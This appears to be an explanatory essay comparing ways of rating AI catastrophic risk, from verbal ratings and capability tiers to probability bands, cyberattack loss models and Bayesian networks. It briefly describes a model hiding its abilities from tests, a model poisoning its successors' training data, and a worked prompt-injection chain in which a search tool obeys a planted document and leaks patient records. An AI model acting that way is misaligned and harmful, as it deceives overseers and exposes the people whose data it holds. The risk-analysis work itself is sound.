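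In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but it weighed the reasons differently, attributing the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

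A rating of "low" doesn't show this disagreement about why the risk is low. Risk that is low because of safeguards may stay low when the next model arrives, but risk that is low because the models aren't capable enough will probably rise with every improvement. The EU code requires providers to report the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold, and on METR's account a more capable model would be an obvious example.

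The word "low" also doesn't show how sure the assessor is. Someone who is confident that the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is probably 0.1% but might be 10% could both write "low". METR's review reads more like the second position. Without figures, readers also can't tell how closely METR and Anthropic agree, because the two may mean different probabilities by "low".

Anthropic gives detailed reasons for its ratings, which readers would not get from a percentage alone. Its February 2026 report assessed eight separate pathways to harm, such as a model that poisons the training data of its successors. Outsiders can criticise this kind of argument step by step. METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on AI that automates research and development, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating. Anthropic could also print a probability range beside each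 rating, a format that helped readers understand the IPCC's terms. METR could then dispute the range as well as the reasoning.

### Limits on likelihood and severity

Koessler and colleagues propose that developers and regulators state directly how much risk is too much by setting risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

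Other industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues add that verbal limits, such as proceeding only if the risk is "low", appear to be very uncommon in regulation.

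They give several arguments for numerical limits. A company that fixes its limit in advance is less able to persuade itself later that the risk it has found is acceptable. It can also spend its safety budget more consistently, because it can hold the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. And a limit on risk leaves engineers free to change the safeguards as they learn what works.

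The main argument against basing decisions directly on risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. A company would also have a reason to produce low estimates, and someone would have to decide how to weigh possible deaths against the benefits of a technology with many uses. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. The company would then base its day-to-day decisions on capability tests.

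For example, a company might decide that its model may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance that some group acquires a biological weapon. It expects ten groups to try each year, so a model that raised each group's chance of success by 0.001 points would reach the limit. The company sets its capability threshold at that level of ability. If a later model would raise each group's chance by 0.02 points, the total would be 0.2 points, or 20 times the limit, and the company would need safeguards that remove 95% of the added risk.

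Much of this example's value is that readers can challenge every figure in it. A critic who thinks that 50 groups will try can work out that the threshold should be five times stricter. The critic couldn't do this if the threshold were stated only in terms of ability, because there would be no such figure to correct.

A single limit also has an open top level, which covers every loss above its threshold. Suppose a regulator allows an added chance of 0.1% per year that AI-assisted criminals cause at least $1 billion in damage. If large losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.15, as found in cyber incidents, the average loss above $1 billion is $7.7 billion, and the limit allows an expected loss of $7.7 million a year. With an exponent of 3, the same limit would allow only $1.5 million. The regulator would need further limits for larger losses, such as the sloping line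 some regulators use to lower the allowed frequency of accidents as the number of deaths rises.

### Why developers prefer tests of ability

The argument for capability tiers is that people can test them. OpenAI said that its models were Critical, and a government institute could check this by giving the models a network to attack. No experiment like this could have confirmed a 3% chance of $100 billion in damage. A developer can also assign a tier within days of finishing a model, while evidence about how often criminals succeed may take years to collect.

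Choosing a tier still involves deciding how much risk is acceptable. A developer that releases models below a threshold with ordinary safeguards has judged the remaining risk tolerable. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that if a company states no limit on acceptable risk, its choice of safeguards implies one that outsiders cannot easily examine.

In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treats the safety levels in Anthropic's original 2023 policy as an ordinal measure of catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe, and asks whether the measure is valid. Unlike biosafety levels, which stop at 4, Anthropic's levels had no defined top. Kasirzadeh worries that an open-ended scale lets a company put off hard questions to some future level and gives the impression that safeguards can always keep pace with AI capabilities.

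She also finds no rigorous justification for the policy's definition of a catastrophe, which includes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Taken at face value, these figures equate one death with roughly $100 million in damage, while the top level of the Delphi study's scale equates one death with $100,000. Both may be reasonable as rough markers of "very bad", but a company that used them to compare a cyberattack with an epidemic would get very different answers from the two.

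Kasirzadeh also objects that whenever a company sets a limit for one model at a time, several models may each stay below the threshold but exceed it together. Numerical limits would at least let someone work out the combined chance.

Collman and colleagues, whose essay the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as their own view, worry more about tests that miss a capability. A test shows the minimum a model can do, and people may later get more out of it. A capable model might also hide its abilities. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, and its test detects 90% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If the test does not flag the model, the developer would record it as below the threshold, although there is still a 2.4% chance that it has crossed.

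Collman and colleagues also object when a framework leaves out a risk. Anthropic's March 2025 policy made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because, the company said, it did not yet understand the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues think a company could justify the omission by arguing that the risk is below some stated percentage, but not by saying it does not understand the risk. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including dangers no one has thought of, even if the first numbers are guesses.

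The three believe that artificial superintelligence would most likely end in disaster at the present level of understanding, so they expect honest figures to count against further development. Whether or not they are right about that, a guess with a number attached is easier to criticise than an unstated assumption. Koessler and colleagues are still right to be cautious about strict rules that depend on such a guess. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, a developer can use it to spot a threshold that looks far too loose, but not to determine whether a risk estimated at 0.9% is really below a limit of 1%.

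### The instruments compared

In the table, "depends" means the result varies with the method an organisation chooses. "Missing likelihood" means a reader cannot get a probability of harm from the rating.

| Instrument | Ordinal arithmetic | Range compression | Open top level | Missing likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends; advises recording likelihood, in words or numbers |
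| ISO/IEC 23894 | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends; allows words or numbers |
| EU code: risk estimates | Depends | Yes, if in words | Depends | Yes, if in words without defined ranges |
| EU code: tiers | No | Yes | Yes, but one tier must lie above the model | Yes, unless the provider adds estimates |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
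| Anthropic's 2023 safety levels | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's verbal risk ratings | No numbers, but combines ratings in words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NVIDIA's 1-to-64 score | Yes | Yes | Leaves out the size of the harm | Yes; likelihood is a rank from 1 to 4 |
| Delphi study's average level | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the study also reports probabilities |
| Risk thresholds proposed by Koessler and colleagues | No | Little, if numerical | Yes, if there is only one limit | No, if numerical |

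## Replacing ratings with bands, probabilities and risk models

A limit such as "at most a 0.1% added chance per year of $1 billion in damage" is useful only if someone can estimate that chance. Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate it for AI. The least quantitative method still uses a grid, but its levels have numerical bounds. In others, researchers drop the grid, assign a probability to each step that leads to a harm, and calculate the expected loss.

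### Probabilistic risk assessment in bands

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into a chain of events and estimates how likely each one is. The method gained prominence during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find how a reactor core could be damaged. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) apply it to general-purpose AI. Because data are scarce, they ask assessors for broad bands instead of exact probabilities. They also choose breadth over depth, because they think asking the right question often matters more than how well it is answered.

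Assessors work through a list of an AI system's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and surroundings that let it act, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They consider harm the system could cause by succeeding, such as devising an effective new scam, and by failing, such as mismanaging a power plant.

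One chain that Wisakanto and colleagues describe closely fits the invented company's search tool. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the tool adds it to its store. Later the tool retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. The company's team might estimate, for the coming year:

- a 25% chance that someone plants such a document
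- a 20% chance that the tool then obeys it
- a 10% chance that patients' records then leave in bulk

The product is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5%. To estimate the middle figure, the team could start from an exercise in which testers attack the tool. If the testers succeeded in 30% of attempts but knew more about the tool than an outsider would, lowering the estimate to 20% is reasonable.

The team then converts its figures into levels. Likelihood has nine, numbered 0 to 8. Level 8 means a chance of at least 1 in 10, and each level from 7 down to 1 is an order-of-magnitude band. Level 0 is for practical impossibilities, at 1 in a trillion or less, which leaves no level for chances between that and 1 in 100 million. Severity has six levels:

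| Severity level | Deaths | Damage starts at | Highest ÷ lowest death toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 to 20 | $10 million | 20 |
| 2 Tragic | 20 to 700 | $200 million | 35 |
| 3 Severe | 700 to 40,000 | $7 billion | 57 |
| 4 Devastating | 40,000 to 3.5 million | $40 billion | 88 |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million to 500 million | $35 trillion | 143 |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | Over 500 million | $400 trillion | 16 (if everyone dies) |

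At levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage figure is $10 million per death. The same ratio would give $400 billion at level 4, so the $40 billion listed there is probably a misprint.

A lookup table turns each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (1 in 10 or more) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
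| 7 (1 in 100) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 (1 in 1,000) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 (1 in 10,000) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 (1 in 100,000) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 (1 in 1 million) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 (1 in 10 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 (1 in 100 million) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 (1 in a trillion or less) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A 0.5% chance of losing $400 million is likelihood 6 and severity 2, so the release of records is rated 4. The deleted database and the refunds fall below the severity scale, so the release now ranks first. Assessors must also write down their assumptions, evidence and reasoning for every scenario, so a manager who opened the file six months later could find the 0.5% estimate.

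### Levels that widen toward the top

The bounds for deaths are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. The first bound is 21, the second is 21 × 34 = 714, the third is 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on. The multiplier keeps growing, so each level up to level 5 covers a wider range than the one below it. For example, a disaster that kills 4 million people and one that kills 400 million are both rated "extreme".

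Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because harm from AI can cascade through society. But cascading harm is a better argument for narrow levels at the top of the scale, where much of the damage from fat-tailed harm falls. The scale still improves on the one in the Delphi study, which put every death toll above a million in a single level.

The lookup table makes the problem worse. For likelihood levels of 5 or more, the risk level usually equals the sum of the two level numbers minus 4. One step on either axis therefore adds one point, although a step in likelihood is tenfold and a step in severity can be more than a hundredfold. Compare two hazards:

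- An 11% chance of killing 1,000 people is likelihood 8 and severity 3, so it gets a 7. It has 110 expected deaths.
- A 0.09% chance of killing 400 million people is likelihood 5 and severity 5, so it gets a 6. It has 360,000 expected deaths.

The grid ranks one risk above another that is more than 3,000 times as large. Aversion to mass deaths cannot justify this order, because the worse catastrophe has the lower rating. Range compression is also severe, because risk level 7 covers everything from 70 expected deaths to almost 5 million.

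The table does better with the rarest catastrophes. It scores them up to three points higher than the sum would, so even a 1-in-50-million chance of killing a billion people gets a 6. Assessors can leave such a hazard off the grid only by calling it practically impossible.

To summarise an assessment, the workbook takes the highest risk level in each group of scenarios and then the highest overall. When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasoning, the team uses the highest well-justified estimate. Summarising by the maximum stops a long list of minor hazards from diluting a serious one, but it makes the result depend on how finely assessors divide a hazard. A 5% chance of killing 1,000 people gets a risk level of 6. If the team splits it into ten routes, each with a 0.5% chance, every route gets a 5 and so does the summary. The Ministry of Defence warns about this "accident splitting".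 A separate chart counts the scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader could notice the ten routes.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

An assessor can avoid the lookup table altogether by calculating with the estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a way to do this, developed at the organisation SaferAI. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to cyberattacks. The method has six steps:

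1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on a benchmark.
5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

For cyberattacks, the factors multiply to give

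expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $200,000 of damage. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI raises these figures to 120 groups, 25 attempts each, a 6% success rate and $250,000 of damage per success. No factor has grown by more than 25%, but the expected loss has more than doubled, to $45 million a year. Unlike the product of two level numbers, this product has a fixed meaning, because all four factors are on ratio scales.

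Murray and colleagues built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs, who trick people with fake messages, to espionage by the most capable states. The others cover data theft, the sale of stolen access, attacks that overload a website, ransomware against small and large firms, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. Each attack consists of steps, such as getting into the network and moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Small improvements at many steps can therefore greatly increase the chance of success. In an attack with six steps, raising the probability of each from 80% to 90% raises the overall chance from 26% to 53%.

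Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small firms. They saw tasks from two benchmarks of hacking ability and judged how well attackers would do with an AI system that could solve each task. For every factor, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two. They revised their answers after a discussion.

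Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for that one scenario, so Murray and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce the estimates for the other eight scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

They arranged the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others, with probabilities attached. In each run of the simulation, a program picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. Each run used only one expert so that the estimates of someone pessimistic about every factor would stay together. After many runs, the results formed a distribution of possible expected losses.

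### What the cyber models found

The AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, and a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised it significantly further. No single factor explained the increase across scenarios, although the number of attempts per attacker was never the main one. More than a year later, OpenAI's models have broken into a hardened test network unaided, so the hypothetical system is probably now the better guide to the risk.

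The uncertainty was large. In the human experts' distribution for ransomware, over three quarters of the simulated losses were below the average, because a few very large losses pulled it up. In almost every scenario, the distribution became wider as AI ability increased. The humans also expected much larger increases than the language model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

The other eight scenarios rely on the language model's estimates alone. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions but suggest the results can still help set priorities. However, if the model underestimates quantities more than probabilities, scenarios in which AI mainly increases the number of attacks or the damage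 will rank too low.

The expected loss fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. One reason is that the language model expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. The language model often replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one. For quantities, the average of each distribution is

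mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose damage per attack without AI is most likely $2 million but could be anywhere from $1 million to $20 million. The mean is $4.8 million. If an estimator then says that AI raises the most likely figure to $2.5 million, with a range of $1 million to $4 million, the mean falls to $2.5 million. The mean almost halves even though the most likely figure rises by a quarter, because the estimator lowered the maximum from $20 million to $4 million.

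The method therefore avoids ordinal arithmetic and range compression, but it can still understate fat-tailed harm. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to include extreme losses when estimating an average, and suggest modelling the tail separately. They add that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

### Reading a loss exceedance curve

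A loss exceedance curve is a graph of those probabilities for every possible amount. The invented company can calculate one from its three original hazards, assuming that they are independent and that each happens at most once a year:

| Total loss in the year | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | 72% |
| $2 million | 30% |
| $10 million | 0.5% |
| $100 million | 0.5% |
| $400 million | 0.5% |

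For example, the company loses $2 million or more only if records are deleted or released. The probability that neither happens is 0.7 × 0.995, or about 70%, so the chance of losing that much is about 30%. The area under the full curve equals the expected loss of $2.63 million a year.

Unlike the average, the curve also shows that the company has a 0.5% chance of ruin each year if it is worth $300 million. The company could mark a limit on the same graph, such as at most a 0.1% chance of losing $100 million. The curve is above that point, so the company would have to cut the chance of a release to a fifth of what it is now.

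The disease outbreak and the stadium collapse, which shared a cell on the grid, are also easy to tell apart on such a graph. Both curves start at a 1% yearly chance of at least 100 deaths. The yearly chance of at least 10,000 deaths is about 1 in 25,000 for the outbreak and 1 in 100 million for the collapse.

A single curve still combines the randomness of events with experts' uncertainty about the probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) follows the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell in recommending several curves when experts disagree. If one of the company's engineers puts the chance of a release at 0.1% and another puts it at 2%, each gets a curve, and managers can see that the two estimates differ twentyfold on the probability of the worst loss but hardly at all on the probabilities of small ones.

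### Updating a threshold with a Bayesian network

A developer also needs to know when new evidence pushes a risk over a limit. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks for this. They would break each threshold into measurable variables, link these in a network and update it as evidence arrives. They illustrate the approach with phishing.

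A small invented network shows how this works. A regulator wants the probability that AI-assisted phishing costs a country over $1 billion next year, and thinks it depends on two things. There is a 40% chance that criminals have an AI system that writes expert-level messages, and, independently, a 50% chance that defences are weak. Experts supply the chance of exceeding $1 billion in each case:

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
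|---|---|---|
| Expert-level AI | 30% | 10% |
| No expert-level AI | 8% | 2% |

Averaging over the defences gives a probability of 20% with expert-level AI and 5% without it, so the overall probability is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%.

Then a test suggests that criminals do have such a system. The test gives this result 90% of the time when they have one and 20% of the time when they don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they have it rises from 40% to

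(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 75%

and the probability of exceeding $1 billion rises to about 16%. If the regulator had set a limit of 15%, the test result would have crossed it.

The regulator can use the same network to compare measures. Before the test, ensuring strong defences would have reduced the 11% chance of losses above $1 billion to 5.2%, almost as much as keeping expert-level AI away from criminals, which would have reduced it to 5%. The regulator can also use the network to infer causes from outcomes. If losses exceed $1 billion, the chance that criminals had expert-level AI is 73%.

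Unlike a capability threshold, a network like this gives a probability of harm, and that probability responds to small changes in the evidence. But the network loses any distinction that its variables leave out. It treats an AI system as either writing at expert level or not, and it treats all losses above $1 billion the same. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the final variable could have states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". Unless those words have numerical bounds, the regulator would get precise probabilities for outcomes that are only vaguely defined.

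### Scarce data and shared mistakes

The most important objection is that nobody has good data for these calculations. Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks or never notice them. Jackson and colleagues say that Bayesian networks can give meaningful results even when data are scarce, but a network gives a result even if its inputs are poor. They concede that there may be too little data to settle whether a risk has crossed a threshold, and that security companies, a major source of data, may exaggerate threats to sell products.

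Experts read the same reports and can make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If any two experts' errors have a correlation of r, averaging n experts reduces the variance of the error to r + (1 − r)/n times that of a single expert. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent ones would, and a thousand only as much as just under two. The five simulated experts in the cyber study were all the same language model, so their errors are probably even more correlated than human experts' errors. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts disagreed less than the humans did and suspect that the personas were too similar.

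Events can share causes too. Suppose an attacker has to defeat three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The attacker succeeds once in a thousand attempts if the failures are independent, but once in ten if one trick defeats all three. Touzet and colleagues criticise published AI estimates for leaving out such dependencies, and note that attackers also learn from failed attempts.

Numerical estimates can also convey false precision. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands partly to prevent this, but an assessor can express uncertainty without them by giving a range. An engineer who puts a probability between 0.05% and 0.4% can report exactly that, whereas the bands would force the engineer to choose between two likelihood levels.

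Dropping the numbers would not produce better data, because a rating of "unlikely" rests on the same kind of guess and makes a mistake harder to find. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If losses then hardly change, people can see that the model was wrong and look for the faulty estimate. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

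This reply is strong for common harms but weak for rare ones. A harm with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 90% chance of not occurring in ten years, and one with a 0.1% yearly chance has a 99% chance, so ten years without either barely help to distinguish the two. For catastrophes, critics can check the steps of an estimate and the logic that joins them, but seldom the final figure.

### Cost and unforeseen attacks

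Quantified models take far longer to build than a risk matrix. The 50 estimates for a single ransomware scenario took weeks or months, and someone has to keep revising them as attackers, defences and AI systems change. That work would be a poor use of time for a hazard as small as the refunds, but it is easier to justify when a developer is deciding whether to release a model that criminals could misuse worldwide. Banded assessments also need time and specialists. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that the deeper versions of theirs may require too many resources for organisations that have few staff or must decide urgently.

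Risk models leave out attacks that nobody thought of. Murray and colleagues favoured scenarios that had been common in the past and excluded those they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This makes estimation easier but could exclude attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. They accept that completely new threats need a different approach. Their models also leave out improvements in defences and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards. Both choices push the estimates up, but nobody knows whether they offset the missing attacks.

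A risk matrix also leaves out any hazard that no one has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend searching systematically, one ability or tool at a time, which could help with either method. But a total in dollars looks more complete than a coloured grid, so anyone who publishes such a total should say which attacks it covers.

### A matrix and a model for the same attacks

The argument for replacing matrices rests mostly on reasoning rather than trials. Jackson and colleagues briefly reject "high/medium/low" charts because the ratings are subjective and too coarse to track small changes in AI ability. The cyber study compares human experts with a language model and does not test a matrix against a calculation. A proper trial would give two groups the same AI hazards, ask one to rate them and the other to estimate probabilities and losses, and later check both sets of answers against what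 happened.

In the ransomware example, criminals attack small firms every year, so the likelihood would be at the top of a matrix with or without AI. The rating could change only if the total damage crossed into a higher severity level. AI raised the expected loss from $20 million to $45 million. On a scale with tenfold levels starting at $10 million, $100 million and so on, both figures are in the same level, so the rating stays the same. A rise of that size would leave the rating unchanged about two times in three, depending on where the starting loss falls within its level. The calculation shows the increase, although its size is only as reliable as the four estimates behind it.

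### Firm limits alongside probabilities

An organisation may not want to rely on a probability that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred when managing its worst risks. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilistic requirements for the broad range of risks with firm guarantees against events they consider unacceptable. A firm guarantee means showing that a system stays safe in a specified situation, regardless of how likely that situation is.

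For example, suppose ordinary code outside the AI model enforces the invented company's planned cap by refusing to return more than 100 records per search. Engineers can test that code thoroughly, and it works equally well whether the chance of an attack is 0.5% or 5%. They could not similarly show that no hidden instruction will ever fool the AI model. Touzet and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to firm guarantees for advanced AI, because developers train these systems on data instead of designing each part and cannot fully explain how they work. They therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

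Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits fixed in advance. They leave policymakers to set those limits, since deciding how much risk to tolerate is not a technical question.

A company that sets firm limits still needs probabilities. An attacker who wants a million records can stay within a per-search cap by running 10,000 searches of 100 records each. The company has to estimate how likely someone is to try that, and how likely its staff are to notice, to decide whether it also needs a daily limit or an alarm.
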